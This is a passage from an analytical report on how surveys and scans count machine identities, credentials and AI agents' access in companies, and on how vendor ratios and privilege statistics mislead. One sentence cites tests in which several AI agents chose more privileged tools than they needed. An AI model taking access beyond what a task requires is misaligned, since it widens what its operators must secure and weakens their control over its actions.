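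The research firm Gartner asked organisations whether their machine identities were increasing, instead of how many they had. According to myITforum's *The Identity Crisis No One Is Ready For* (2026), 94% of organisations in Gartner's 2025 survey were dealing with more machine identities, largely because of AI and AI agents. ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* reports that 76% of organisations in a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, saw growth. Managers can answer this kind of question more reliably, because they may know that their company has been adding machine identities without knowing whether it has 5,000 or 500,000. But a company that added ten accounts and one that added a million would both answer yes. It is harder for managers to say why the number grew, because they would need to know which of the new identities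 an AI directs.

### What the respondents could know

Results from several of the surveys suggest that respondents were guessing. Only 22% of ConductorOne's respondents said they had full visibility of their machine identities, down from 30% a year earlier. Only 12% of ManageEngine's had automated the management of such identities from creation to removal. Gartner's *The rising need for machine identity security in comprehensive IAM* (2025) lists among its main findings that organisations struggle to assess what machine identities they have. This fits the model that Kurtz and Krawiecka cite, in which a company starts out seeing less than a tenth of its machine identities. A manager at such a company could count the visible accounts accurately and still report a total that is too low by a factor of ten.

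In Omada's survey, executives were also far more likely than other respondents to report ratios of 50 to 1 or higher. Omada concludes that organisations often underestimate the number of machine identities because practitioners base their answers on the identities they manage themselves. This may be right, since someone who looks after one cloud platform sees only part of the company. But executives may have less information than practitioners, and may be repeating ratios from the security industry's reports and sales presentations. Omada did not compare either group's answers with the accounts in their systems, so its survey cannot show which group was more accurate.

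On a related question, practitioners seem more reliable than senior leaders. ManageEngine found that 80% of senior leaders believed their organisation tracked dormant or ownerless machine accounts, while barely half of practitioners agreed. IT Brew puts the share of mid-level managers and IT staff who confirmed it at between 50% and 70%. McDaniel explains the gap by saying that people lower down know about the servers under desks and the systems that nobody officially approved. Help Net Security adds that executives see dashboards that count the accounts a tool covers but don't show what those accounts can do.

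Palo Alto Networks found a similar split over least privilege, the practice of giving each identity only the access it needs. Among C-level executives, 54% believed their organisation was completely effective at enforcing it continuously, while 61% of practitioners disagreed. If executives also tend to give higher ratios, as they did in Omada's survey, a sample in which 86% are executives or senior managers will produce a higher average than one with more practitioners. C-level executives and senior managers made up 56% of Omada's sample. The surveys' ratios could therefore differ even if every respondent worked for the same company.

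### Who pays for the numbers

All four companies that published these ratios sell products for managing identities. Palo Alto Networks ends its report with a page on Idira, its platform for securing "every human, AI, and machine identity", and recommends that companies combine their separate identity tools. A webinar advertisement by Palo Alto Networks (2026) opens with the ratio of 109 to 1 and then describes the problems with "disconnected point tools". It also presents a forecast by managers as fact when it describes AI agents as "scaling another 85% this year". When CyberArk joined the company, Palo Alto Networks' *Securing Every Identity in the Age of AI* used a ratio of more than 80 to 1 to argue that identity security had become essential.

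A sponsor's interests can affect the result without any fabrication. The sponsor chooses what counts as a machine identity, and a wider definition gives a larger number. The identity company One Identity, on a page promoting its *Gartner Research to Cut Through Machine Identity and AI Agent Market Hype*, complains that "non-human identity" has become a catch-all for identities, accounts and credentials. A sponsor also decides whether to publish an average or a typical value, and has little reason to check an answer that seems too high. However, ConductorOne sells a similar product and published a figure that makes the problem look smaller than its competitors' ratios do. A commercial interest is a reason to ask for the survey's wording and the spread of answers, which are better evidence about the result than the sponsor's motives are.

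The journalist Tom Spring makes the commercial criticism more bluntly in Security Point Break's *The Identity Industry Found a Better Customer* (2026). He contrasts the ratio of 80 to 1 in a 2026 report by the consultancy KPMG with the ratios between 25 to 1 and 50 to 1 that speakers commonly gave at an industry conference the same year. If sellers cannot agree within a factor of three, he argues, "that's not a measurement". He connects the ratios to the money in the market, citing the $120 million that the start-up Oasis Security raised in early 2026 to manage the access of machines and AI agents, and the $627.9 million that CrowdStrike paid for SGNL, another identity company.

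These estimates are all cited as descriptions of the typical enterprise, but the survey results differ by much more than a factor of three. A threefold difference would not be damning if the estimates covered different kinds of company, since a bank and a cloud software firm might well differ by more. Agreement between sources can also mislead. KPMG's ratio of 80 to 1 is so close to CyberArk's 82 to 1 that it may be the same estimate repeated, and a reader who sees both could mistake one survey for two.

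### Whether a repeated survey can show the direction

The best defence of the CyberArk series does not depend on its level. Suppose that managers always report k times the true ratio, because they count too broadly or miss most of their accounts. If R is the true ratio, the survey gives k·R each year, and the growth from 2025 to 2026 is:

(k₂₀₂₆ · R₂₀₂₆) / (k₂₀₂₅ · R₂₀₂₅) = 109 / 82 ≈ 1.33

If managers' estimates were wrong by the same factor k in both years, k cancels and the true ratio grew by a third, even if k was ten. Vanson Bourne's method gives some support to the assumption that k stayed the same. The firm aimed for a comparable scope and sample in 2025 so that CyberArk could compare selected findings with earlier years, and the 2026 edition covered the same countries. The Gartner and SANS surveys also suggest an increase.

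The defence fails if k changed by as much as a third, which could have happened in several ways. The survey may have asked about agents separately or included smaller companies, or managers may have started to count chatbots. Published ratios can also influence later answers, since security managers read the trade press. For example, Help Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1* put the 2026 ratio in its headline. A manager who has seen that number may well start from it when asked for an estimate.

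CyberArk's published ratio can change quickly without any change in companies' systems. CyberArk's *AI Surge Drives a 40-1 Ratio of Machine-to-Human Identities* (2025) appeared in February, two months before the company announced a ratio of 82 to 1. Read as a series, the two figures would suggest that machine identities doubled in two months, which did not happen. CyberArk was probably still using an older estimate in February, yet it named AI as a cause of both figures.

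CyberArk's 2025 release gave no number of agents per person, so the 2026 figure of 79, the part of the survey that bears most directly on AI, cannot be compared with an earlier year as the total can. The 2026 respondents' forecasts do imply a result for the next edition. If agents grow by 85%, all machine identities by 77% and human identities by 56%, the ratio in 2027 will be about 124 to 1, made up of 94 agents and the same 30 ordinary machine identities as in 2026. A result close to that, from the same questions and a similar sample, would show that managers' estimates were consistent from one year to the next, but not that they were close to the number of agents in the companies' systems.

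## Counts taken from company systems and public code

Several companies sell software that reads the lists of accounts in a company's systems, and they have published totals from their customers' systems. GitGuardian searches public code for keys that developers have left there by mistake. Unlike the surveys, these counts don't depend on what managers remember or guess, but the ratios from company systems vary even more than those from the surveys, from about 4 machine identities per human one to 40,000.

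### How 45 to 1 became 40,000 to 1

Sysdig's *2025 Cloud-Native Security and Usage Report* (2025) gives averages of 915 users and 41,605 service accounts per organisation, a ratio of about 45 to 1. Sysdig, which sells cloud security software, calls this "a 40,000x difference" and announced in March 2025 that machine identities outnumber humans 40,000 to 1 (Sysdig, 2025). It seems to have subtracted the averages instead of dividing them, since 41,605 minus 915 is 40,690. Quinn (2025) printed both averages under the headline *Machine Identities Now Outnumber Humans 40,000 to 1* without remarking on the mismatch.

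For its ratio, Sysdig counted service accounts registered with cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so short-lived containers are unlikely to explain the result. These accounts normally stay in place after a container stops, and a thousand containers can run under the same one. Sysdig reports separately that 60% of containers last a minute or less. A company that gave each container its own identity and added them up over a year could reach a very large total, but Sysdig didn't calculate the ratio that way.

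A few customers had a large effect on the averages. One had more than 1.6 million unassigned service accounts, which would raise the average by 16,000 in a sample of 100 organisations. Sysdig therefore also gives averages that exclude the 11% of organisations with excessive numbers of users or service accounts. Those averages are 152 users and 5,330 service accounts, or 35 service accounts per user. If Sysdig's only change was to remove those organisations, they held almost 90% of all the service accounts in the sample, but Sysdig also mentions "some data manipulation".

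The number of users is no more reliable. Organisations had up to 67 times as many users on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, as on Amazon's or Google's. Sysdig found that Azure adds a user whenever someone signs in to another application that relies on Microsoft's login service, so one employee with the usual Office programs can appear as seven users. Nearly 15% of organisations had no users, probably because their staff sign in through an outside login service and the cloud platform doesn't list them. The ratio of machine identities to users can't be calculated for these organisations.

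A year later, Sysdig (2026) reported that human users made up 2.8% of the identities in its customers' cloud systems, which means there were about 35 machine identities for each human one. This ratio is 99.9% lower than the 2025 headline, about a quarter lower than the true ratio of the 2025 averages, and the same as the ratio of the 2025 averages without the extreme organisations. Morin (2026), in *Cloud security has hit its human limits*, describes the 2.8% as a share of "the accounts analyzed", which doesn't make clear whether Sysdig had removed extreme organisations again. Morin, who wrote the 2026 report, also says that human accounts are riskier than machine ones, whereas Sysdig had said the opposite in 2025. Sysdig may have changed its definitions, its sample or both, so the 2025 and 2026 ratios cannot show a trend.

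If the 2025 ratio of 35 to 1 is the right comparison, though, the ratio stayed the same while AI-specific software packages in customers' systems grew 25-fold. Sysdig connects the small human share to automation, "especially as AI coding agents gain widespread popularity", but a large wave of new accounts for agents should have raised the ratio. The lack of change is consistent with many agents working through existing accounts. This is weak evidence, because a software package isn't an agent and the number of human accounts may have grown too.

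### Which humans the scans count

Veza (2025), which sells software that maps who has access to what in a company, reported a ratio of 17 to 1 in December 2025, based on millions of identities at large organisations in finance, healthcare, technology, retail and the public sector. Cabra (2025), in *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl, Secret Exposure*, reports 144 to 1 among customers of Entro Security, which sells tools for managing machine identities. According to Help Net Security's *Secrets are leaking everywhere, and bots are to blame* (2025), Entro's data covers cloud platforms, code repositories, online business applications and the tools that build and test software. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023) gives 10 to 1, based on more than 500 assessments of cloud systems.

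Differences in what counts as a machine identity don't explain this spread well. Veza has one of the longest lists: workloads, service accounts, API keys, bots, tokens, automation tools and certificates. Yet its ratio is about half of Sysdig's 35 to 1, which covers only service accounts. Microsoft's ratio is one of the lowest, although including virtual machines and containers should have made it one of the highest.

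Differences in who counts as a human explain more. Security Boulevard's *Analysis Uncovers Raft of Identity Issues in the Cloud* (2024) describes a scan by Sonrai Security that found an average of 11,290 identities per organisation, 19% of them human. That comes to about 9,100 machine identities and 2,100 human ones, or 4 to 1. Sysdig counted 5,330 service accounts and 152 users per organisation after removing the extreme organisations. Sonrai found 1.7 times as many machine identities per organisation as Sysdig did, but 14 times as many human ones, so its ratio of machines to humans was an eighth of Sysdig's. The two companies' customers may differ in size, but a larger customer would normally have more of both.

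A scan of a cloud platform covers only the people with an account there, mostly engineers and administrators. Veza checks accounts against human resources records, so it probably counts people from every department. The invented firm with 1,000 staff and 50,000 machine identities shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 5,000 of these identities are cloud service accounts, 150 of the staff can sign in to the cloud platform, 350 use the developers' tools, and employees have three accounts each on average.

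| Machine identities counted | Humans counted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 cloud service accounts | 150 people with cloud logins | 33 to 1 |
| All 50,000 | 350 people who use the developers' tools | 143 to 1 |
| All 50,000 | 1,000 employees | 50 to 1 |
| All 50,000 | 3,000 accounts held by employees | 17 to 1 |

All four ratios are correct, and they cover most of the range that security companies have published. The firm's AI access, 200 in the earlier example, is the same in every row.

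### Entro's arithmetic

Entro Security's *The NHI & Secrets Risk Report H1 2025* (2025) compares its ratio of 144 to 1 with 92 to 1 in the first half of 2024. Both ratios come from the same company a year apart, so they look more like a trend than Sysdig's do. Cabra reports that the number of machine identities rose by 44% and the ratio by 56%. Since the ratio is the number of machine identities divided by the number of humans, these two percentages also show what happened to the humans:

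1.44 / 1.56 ≈ 0.92

The number of people fell by about 8%. A count of 27 million machine identities, at 144 per person, implies 187,500 people in 2025. A year earlier, there would have been 18.75 million machine identities and, at 92 per person, about 204,000 people. If the number of people had stayed the same, the 44% growth in machine identities would have raised the ratio from 92 to 132.

It is more likely that Entro's mix of customers changed than that its customers cut 8% of their staff in a year. But a young company usually gains customers, which would add people to the sample. Perhaps Entro measured the 44% only at companies that were customers in both years, and the ratio at all its customers. In that case, if new customers with a ratio of 200 to 1 employed 17% of the people in the 2025 sample, the overall ratio would be 144 to 1 without anyone losing a job. Or Entro may have averaged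 the companies' individual ratios, which would give a software start-up with 30 staff as much weight as a bank.

Entro Security's earlier report, *2025 State of Non-Human Identities and Secrets in Cybersecurity* (2025), warns that its data may reflect the particular concerns of the company's customers. Cabra describes those customers as organisations that already prioritise the security of machine identities. They may have more machine identities than other companies, or may only have found more of them.

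### How much of the growth came before agents

Agents that act through a company's tools became common during 2025, after the Model Context Protocol first appeared in November 2024. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found 22 commits (saved changes to code) on public GitHub that named Claude Code as a co-author in January 2025, and 2.16 million in December. Counts of machine identities and credentials from before 2025 therefore measure ordinary automation almost entirely, and they were already high.

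Microsoft's ratio of 10 to 1 was double the ratio in its *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021). Agents cannot have caused the doubling, because Simons (2023) announced the newer ratio in March 2023, only a few months after the release of ChatGPT. More than 80% of the workload identities in 2023 had been inactive for 90 days, twice the share in 2021. The number of active workload identities per human identity therefore fell from about 3 (60% of 5) to less than 2 (under 20% of 10).

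Other early counts were even higher. In a 2023 scan by the start-up Stack Identity, humans made up 4% of cloud identities, or one for every 24 machine identities, according to CIO Influence's *New IAM Research by Stack Identity Finds Machine Identities Dominate Shadow Access*. The managers in CyberArk's 2022 survey gave a ratio of 45 machine identities to each human one, and Entro's count had reached 92 to 1 by the first half of 2024.

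Entro's later figures cover the first months in which agents could have made much difference. The number of machine identities grew by 8.25 million from the previous year to 27 million in 2025, so growth accounted for 31% of the total. Agents could hold a larger share if companies also replaced old accounts with new ones for agents. But nearly half of the active identities were more than a year old, so at most a little over half could have been created for agents. The true share is probably far smaller, because much of that year passed before agents were common and Cabra gives two other causes for the growth: the automatic building and testing of software, and connections to outside services.

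None of these scans counts the identities that AI agents use separately from the rest. The headline of Veza's announcement refers to an "explosion" of machine and AI agent identities, but the announcement gives no count of agents and doesn't include them in its list of machine identities. Sysdig counts AI software packages, which shows that a company runs AI software but not which accounts the software can use. Entro lists three causes of the growth but doesn't say how much each contributed.

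The *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026), from the security company Tenable, found that 18% of organisations had roles with seriously excessive permissions that Amazon's AI services could take on. This is closer to a measure of AI access than any ratio, because it combines what an identity can reach with whether an AI service can use it. But it counts organisations, so a company with one such role counts the same as a company with a thousand, and it doesn't show how many of the roles an AI model actually uses.

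The dates limit how much of the count agents can explain, but they don't limit how much access agents have, because agents can also take over old accounts.

### Keys left in public code

GitGuardian scans new commits on public GitHub for secrets, which include API keys, tokens, passwords and private keys. Developers publish them by accident, for example by uploading a program with a database password written into it. In 2025 GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets, 34% more than in 2024 and the largest annual increase it has recorded. It presents this as evidence of how AI has changed software development.

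But leaks were growing quickly before agents arrived. GitGuardian counted 11 million in 2021, 14 million in 2022, 18 million in 2023 and 21 million in 2024, an increase of about 24% a year. At that rate, the 2025 total would have been around 26.5 million, about 2 million less than GitGuardian found.

The number of leaked secrets also rose roughly in line with the amount of code. Public commits increased by 43% in 2025 and active developers by 33%, so there were slightly fewer leaked secrets per commit than the year before and about as many per developer. AI may well have caused part of the increase in commits, since it lets more people write programs and write them faster. But commits with Claude Code as co-author made up only 0.4% of the public commits that GitGuardian scanned and 0.9% of the leaks. They leaked secrets at about twice the normal rate over the year, though by December the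 rate had fallen to that of commits by humans alone. Other coding assistants also contributed to the leaks. GitGuardian concludes that "AI did not create secrets sprawl" but that AI is making it worse.

A leak count is also a poor guide to how many credentials exist. It measures mistakes, so a company that stops its developers from publishing keys can reduce leaks without closing any accounts. Public GitHub includes students' exercises and hobby projects, and more than half of its active developers in 2025 made their first commit that year.

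In late 2025, malicious software known as Shai-Hulud 2 spread through packages that JavaScript developers install and collected the secrets it found on each machine. GitGuardian analysed the secrets taken from 6,943 machines, 59% of them servers that build and test software automatically and the rest personal computers. It found secrets in 294,842 places, but only 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. The average per machine is therefore 42 if every copy counts, about 5 if each different secret counts once, and about 0.5 if only working secrets count, a nearly 80-fold range. An agent on a developer's laptop can find and use these kinds of credentials.

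### Access to AI and access held by AI

GitGuardian found 1,275,105 secrets for AI services among the leaks of 2025, 81% more than the year before. Most keys to AI services let a person or program use the AI, so this increase is weak evidence that AI systems themselves hold more access.

A key to an AI model lets a program use the model and shows the provider whom to charge. It doesn't give the model access to the key holder's systems, just as a restaurant's key for the map on its website doesn't let the mapping company into the restaurant's accounts. GitGuardian found 113,000 new keys of this kind for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek alone, none of which lets a DeepSeek model read a file or send an email.

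AI holds access through a key when the key opens something other than the AI model itself and the model decides how to use it. Suppose a company builds an agent to answer customers' questions about orders. The agent's program uses one key to send each question to a model provider. The model outputs a request for the order history, and the program uses a second key to fetch that history from the company's database. A count of machine identities may include both keys, but only the database key adds to the access that AI holds. If the company used the model only to translate product descriptions, it would still need the first key, but the model would have no access to the company's systems.

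The category of AI services also includes keys that are hard to classify. GitGuardian lists search services such as Brave Search and Firecrawl, which supply a model with web pages. These keys give an agent some access, though mostly to public information. Dify and Coze are platforms for building agents, and GitGuardian warns that Coze's tokens often carry broad permissions over a whole account. A thief with one might be able to control the owner's agents and whatever they can reach. Leaks of keys for this supporting software grew five times as fast as leaks of keys for the main model providers, so part of the rise may come from agents getting more tools.

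The growth rate of 81% is also uncertain. GitGuardian added 105 detectors in 2025, many of them for AI services, and says its software now recognises keys it would once have classed as generic. It reprocessed its older data with an improved filter for false alarms, but if it did not also search that data with the new detectors, part of the growth comes from better detection. GitHub blocks many common types of key before they become public, but its protection lags behind new AI providers, so their keys are more likely to get through. The growth rates for single services are even less reliable. GitGuardian's report gives a 1,255% rise in leaks of Brave Search keys, while its blog gives 135%.

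Even if the total is accurate, secrets for AI services made up only about 4.5% of all leaks in 2025 and about 8% of the increase in leaks (570,000 of 7.3 million). The rest were keys and passwords for other things, such as databases and messaging systems. Some of those may belong to agents, but GitGuardian cannot tell from a database password whether a person, a script or an AI model was going to use it.

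Files that set up the Model Context Protocol are an exception, because they are meant to connect a model to outside tools. Such a file lists the connecting programs for the AI application to start and often contains the keys those programs need. When the model requests a customer's record, for example, the connecting program signs in to the database with the key from the file and returns the result. A key in one of these files is therefore a credential that someone has set up for an AI to use, even though the model may never receive the key.

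GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in these files on public GitHub in 2025. They are about one in 1,200 of the year's leaks, and are the part of its count that comes closest to measuring access held by AI. The number of leaked keys that agents could use is certainly higher, because developers also keep keys in other files that an agent can read. But GitGuardian could only confirm that 2,117 of the 24,008 worked when it found them. Some of the rest may have expired or been left over from experiments. Official setup guides showed keys written directly into the file, which encouraged developers to do the same.

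The working keys differed greatly in the access they gave. About 14% (roughly 300 keys) were for PostgreSQL databases, and GitGuardian notes that database credentials often let the holder change data as well as read it. About a third were for three web search and retrieval services. GitGuardian also found a flaw in Smithery, a service that hosts connecting programs for the protocol, which exposed a single token with excessive permissions. The token gave control of more than 3,000 hosted servers and access to the keys of thousands of customers.

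## Measurements of privilege and of credential lifetime

The Smithery token and a key that can only search the web each add one to a count of credentials. A count would come closer to measuring access if it weighted each identity by how much that identity can reach and for how long. This weighting would supply r, the reach of each identity, in the formula for AI access, but not c, the extent to which an AI directs the identity. Even a well-weighted count could therefore mostly measure ordinary automation.

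### A few identities hold most of the permissions

Veza (2025) found that 0.01% of its customers' machine identities hold 80% of all cloud permissions. In a company with a million machine identities and the same distribution, 100 identities would hold 80% of the permissions. Each of them would have, on average, about 40,000 times as many permissions as each of the other identities.

If the company doubles its ordinary identities, and the new ones have as many permissions on average as the old, the count of identities rises by almost 100% but the number of permissions rises by only 20%. If the company instead adds another 100 powerful identities, the count rises by 0.01% and the number of permissions by 80%.

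A new agent with its own narrow account would belong to the ordinary group, as most containers probably would. But if an administrator lets an agent use one of the 100 powerful accounts, the agent gets 0.8% of the company's cloud permissions and the number of accounts stays the same.

Because of this concentration, a security team with a million identities would need to investigate only 100 by hand to learn whether an AI directs the accounts that hold 80% of the cloud permissions. Veza's sample contains only 2,188 such identities, according to Help Net Security's *Non-human identities push identity security into uncharted territory*. Veza has not published how many of them an AI directs.

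The 80% might not refer to permissions, though. Veza's announcement uses that word, but Help Net Security writes that the 2,188 identities controlled 80% of cloud "resources". If 2,188 identities hold 80% of permissions, all the others together have the remaining 20%. But many identities can reach the same database, so if 2,188 identities can reach 80% of resources, two million others might be able to reach the same ones. Veza's *Identity Is the New Control Plane* refers to a very small percentage of machine identities holding the majority of access, which fits either reading.

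Veza also pooled data from many companies. If a few of them run very large cloud systems, their administrative accounts could hold most of the permissions in the sample, and permissions at a typical company might be more evenly distributed.

Veza's announcement gives 96,000 permissions for "the average identity", while Help Net Security gives the same number for the average worker. The second version is more plausible. If 2,188 identities are 0.01% of the machine identities in the sample, there are about 22 million of them. At 96,000 permissions each, they would hold about 2.1 trillion, but Veza measured only a little over 230 billion permissions in total. An AI agent that borrows an average employee's logins could therefore have up to 96,000 permissions, left over from years of role changes and temporary grants.

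### Granted, used and effective access

A company can measure an account's privilege in at least three ways. Granted access is what the rules attached to the account allow. Used access is the part of granted access that the account has used over some period, often 90 days. Effective access is everything the account can reach, including through roles it can take on and other accounts it can use.

Suppose the nightly backup program's account can read and delete files in 50 folders, for a total of 100 granted permissions. In the past 90 days, the program has read files in 40 of the folders and deleted nothing, so it has used 40 permissions. The account can also change the settings of a server that signs in as the payroll application, which has 300 permissions of its own. The account's effective access is therefore 400 permissions, ten times what it uses.

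The 40 permissions the backup program used are a fair guide to what it will do next, but an agent's past use is a much poorer guide. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose a more privileged tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. The paper also observes that excess authority persists because the people and programs that hold it never use most of it. Companies that give agents the same excess authority cannot assume it will go unused.

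Effective access is the best basis for r, but a sum of effective permissions doesn't reflect how much each one matters. Veza defines effective permissions as those that let an identity actually create, read, write or delete something, and its published shares and averages appear to count each one equally. An account that can read 10,000 product photos would then seem 10,000 times as powerful as one that can only delete the customer database, although the second could put the company out of business. If someone uploads another 10,000 photos, the first account's total doubles.

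This way of counting may explain part of the concentration Veza found. An administrator's account usually has every right over every resource, so each new file adds several permissions to it, but none to the account of a small program that cannot open the file. The administrator is more powerful, but perhaps not 40,000 times as powerful in any sense that matters for safety.

In 2023 Microsoft took a step towards weighting permissions by labelling as high-risk those that could cause data leakage, service disruption or service degradation. More than half of the 40,000 permissions on the main cloud platforms met this definition, so the label does little to rank them. It may well apply both to deleting a database and to reading a confidential file, since reading can leak data.

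Microsoft also gives each identity a score called the Permission Creep Index, which compares the permissions it has with those it uses and accounts for its access to high-risk resources. Administrators can use the score to find accounts whose permissions could be reduced. The score could mislead as a measure of AI access, because an agent that used all its permissions could score better than an idle script with the same access.

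### How definitions change the result

In September 2024, Entro Security (2024) announced that 97% of machine identities had excessive privileges. Less than a year later, Cabra reported that nearly 9% of the machine identities on Amazon's cloud had too much privilege and that 5.5% had administrator rights. The difference between 97% and 9% does not reflect a real drop of that size. The 2024 announcement doesn't define "excessive", and its data came from surveys and other companies' reports as well as from customers' systems. Entro Security's full report from the same year puts the figure at 90%, and for tokens rather than identities.

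The 2025 figure does have a definition (the identity has more access than it uses), but Entro cannot have applied it strictly. Hardly any program uses everything that an administrator can do, so nearly all of the 5.5% of identities with administrator rights should be among the 9%. Only about 3.5% of identities would then have lesser rights that they don't fully use, and the other 91% would have to use every permission they have, whereas Microsoft found that identities used just 1% of theirs. Entro presumably counted only identities with much more access than they use.

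Microsoft's results are also hard to reconcile with Veza's. Over half of the identities in Microsoft's 2023 data were "super admins", with access to all permissions and all resources. If 500,000 out of a million identities each had every permission, any 100 of them would hold at most 0.02% of all the permissions granted, not Veza's 80%. Both companies could be right if Microsoft counted any identity with full control of a single cloud project as a super admin, even for a small test project, while Veza added up permissions across whole companies.

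Microsoft's numbers are also hard to reconcile. With ten workload identities for each human one, humans made up about 9% of identities and could make up at most 18% of super admins, so workload identities should have made up at least 82%. Microsoft says only that they made up more than 40%. It may have averaged the results of its assessments without weighting them by company size.

Researchers can define excess more precisely by comparing what a program is allowed to do with what its code needs. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) did this for 789 serverless applications, programs that a cloud platform starts only when something calls them. It found that 47.7% had permissions they didn't need, and 18.8% had unneeded permissions that could let them obtain further rights. Twelve applications had unneeded permissions that could help an attacker avoid detection. The 18.8% figure is more useful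 for measuring reach, because some unneeded permissions hardly matter.

Even when excess privilege is carefully defined, the share of programs that have it depends on the kind of software. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a study that found excess privileges in 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, the scripts that build and test code automatically. These scripts and the serverless applications are mostly the kind of automation companies used long before they had agents, so excess privilege is not a sign that an AI is involved.

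The unit can matter as much as the definition. Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026) reports that 52% of machine identities have critical excessive permissions. Brinton Taylor, a marketing manager at Tenable, says in Information Security Buzz that 52% of organisations have such identities. For 100 companies with 10,000 machine identities each, the first figure would mean 520,000 identities with critical excessive permissions, while the second could mean as few as 52, one in each of 52 companies.

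Veza classifies permissions instead of identities and gets a milder result. Help Net Security reports that Veza classified 55% of permissions as safe and compliant in 2025, compared with 70% in 2024. Microsoft's approach, which treats unused permissions as a risk, would have classified 99% as a problem. Most of the change came from "ungoverned" permissions, many of which belong to accounts created outside the company's central identity tools. These rose from 5% to 28%, so the remaining problem categories, which include excess privilege, must have fallen from 25% to 17%. A reader could cite the same data as evidence that permissions had become less safe or that excess privilege had declined.

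### How old the credentials are

Age looks easier to measure than privilege, since most systems record when they create an account or key. Cabra reports that 7.5% of machine identities in cloud systems were between 5 and 10 years old, and that over 2% of active secrets were more than a decade old. Cabra contrasts these figures with the median tenure of a human employee, 3.9 years. But half of all employees have been in their jobs longer than that, so probably far more than 7.5% have passed five years. Nearly half of the active machine identities in Entro's data were over a year old, so their median age was about one year, which is less than the median employee's tenure.

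Five-year-old accounts predate today's AI agents, so they are mostly evidence about earlier automation and about how much standing access companies could give to agents.

Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) provides a better series, because Datadog, which sells monitoring software, explains its method and repeats the measurement. For each account with at least one active key, it records the age of the oldest. Between 2023 and 2026, the share with a key older than three years rose from 20% to 30% among user accounts on Amazon's cloud, and from about 17% to 29% among service accounts on Google's. Among applications registered with Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, the share fell from about 17% in 2024 to about 13% in 2026.

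An improvement in security can raise the share of keys that are old. Suppose a company has 1,000 accounts with keys, and 200 of the keys are more than three years old. It then moves 333 of its newer programs to short-lived credentials. The 200 old keys are now 30% of the remaining 667 instead of 20% of 1,000, although the number of old keys hasn't changed. Something similar may be happening on Amazon's cloud. Among organisations that run GitHub's automated workflows on Amazon's cloud, the share using only short-lived credentials for those workflows rose from 37% in 2024 to 54% in 2026.

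Whether the keys appear to be getting older also depends on the cut-off. Datadog (2025) found that 59% of the Amazon user accounts had a key older than one year. The 2026 data imply that this fell to about 57%, even though the share over three years old rose.

The share of organisations on Microsoft's platform using its AI services grew from 11% to 16% in the year to September 2026, while old keys became less common there. This is a reason not to treat key age as a sign of AI access, although it covers only one platform, and using an AI service is different from running agents.

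Leaked keys show more directly how long credentials last. GitGuardian retested keys that had worked when it found them in public code. Of those found in 2022, 64% still worked four years later. The share was 66% for 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025. Roughly a quarter of the 2025 keys had stopped working quite soon, but the shares for 2022 to 2024 differ by only a few percentage points. This suggests that owners who don't withdraw a leaked key quickly seldom do so later.

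If the owners of these keys knew about the leak, they had more reason than usual to replace them. Many probably didn't know, and public code includes many hobby projects, so the results may not hold for companies. However, the results show that a credential can remain valid after its original purpose has ended. Hardly anyone can have created a key for an AI agent in 2022, but if an agent finds one of these keys today, there is about a two-thirds chance that the key still works.

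### How often companies replace credentials

Rotating a credential means replacing it with a new one and cancelling the old. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026) reports that 92% of organisations "fail to rotate the majority" of their machine credentials every 90 days, but the survey's other results contradict this. Greene's *2026 ITDR Report* (2026) puts the share that rotate fewer than half at 59%, and a further 15% don't know their rate, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*. The 92% appears to be every organisation outside the 8% that, according to SANS, rotate more than 75% of their credentials every 90 days.

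Those three groups make up 82%, which leaves 18% of organisations that rotate between half and three-quarters of their credentials. In total, about 26% of respondents therefore reported rotating a majority of their credentials, and 15% could not say. Rotation is still poor, but the share that reported not rotating a majority is 59%, not 92%.

The magazine's headline also changes the meaning of the result on growth. The 76% is the share of organisations whose machine identities increased, not the size of the increase. The survey did not establish that AI agents caused the growth, which ITPro attributes to "machine-to-machine processes" in general. The SANS Institute's question about AI covered "agentic AI or automations that require credentials", so a company that used only scheduled scripts could truthfully be among the 73% that answered yes.

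SANS surveyed just over 500 security professionals, 85% of them in the United States, and Greene writes that the sponsors had no role in the design or analysis. According to ITPro, companies put off rotating credentials partly because they fear breaking a service account and the systems that rely on it. The programs that use an old account may have no current owner who could fix them.

By contrast, roughly 72% of respondents in Sophos' *The State of Identity Security 2026* (2026) said they rotate or audit service accounts and other machine identities at least every three months. Sophos, a security company, commissioned the survey, which asked 5,000 IT and security leaders in 17 countries how often they "rotate/audit" these identities. About 11% answered continually, 23% weekly and 38% quarterly.

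The results probably differ from those of SANS because Sophos asked about rotating or auditing, so a company that reads through a list of its accounts every quarter counts even if it replaces no keys. Sophos also didn't ask what proportion of its accounts each company covered. In its key findings, Sophos uses weekly as the threshold and reports that only 34% of organisations rotate or audit regularly. A looser threshold would give 72% from the same answers.

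How often a key is rotated is also a poor measure of how long access lasts. If a company replaces a service account's key every 90 days for five years, it issues about 20 keys, but the program behind the account has the same access throughout. Rotation limits how long a thief can use a stolen key, but not how long an agent keeps its access if it receives each new key as part of its normal work.

### Credentials issued and credentials live

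A count may cover the credentials that a company issues over a period or those that are live at one moment. If a company issues them at a steady rate, the two are connected by a simple formula:

live credentials = rate of issue × average lifetime

The same rule gives the number of people in a shop. If 60 customers arrive every hour and each stays for ten minutes, about ten are inside at any time.

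Suppose a company issues 10,000 tokens a day and each lasts 15 minutes. A day has 1,440 minutes, so about 104 tokens are live at once (10,000 × 15 / 1,440). The company also issues 100 keys a year, and each lasts five years, so 500 keys are live at once. In the last column of the table, each token has a weight of 20, because it allows broad changes to the company's systems, and each key has a weight of 1.

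| Credential | Issued in a year | Live at once | Live, weighted by reach |
|---|---|---|---|
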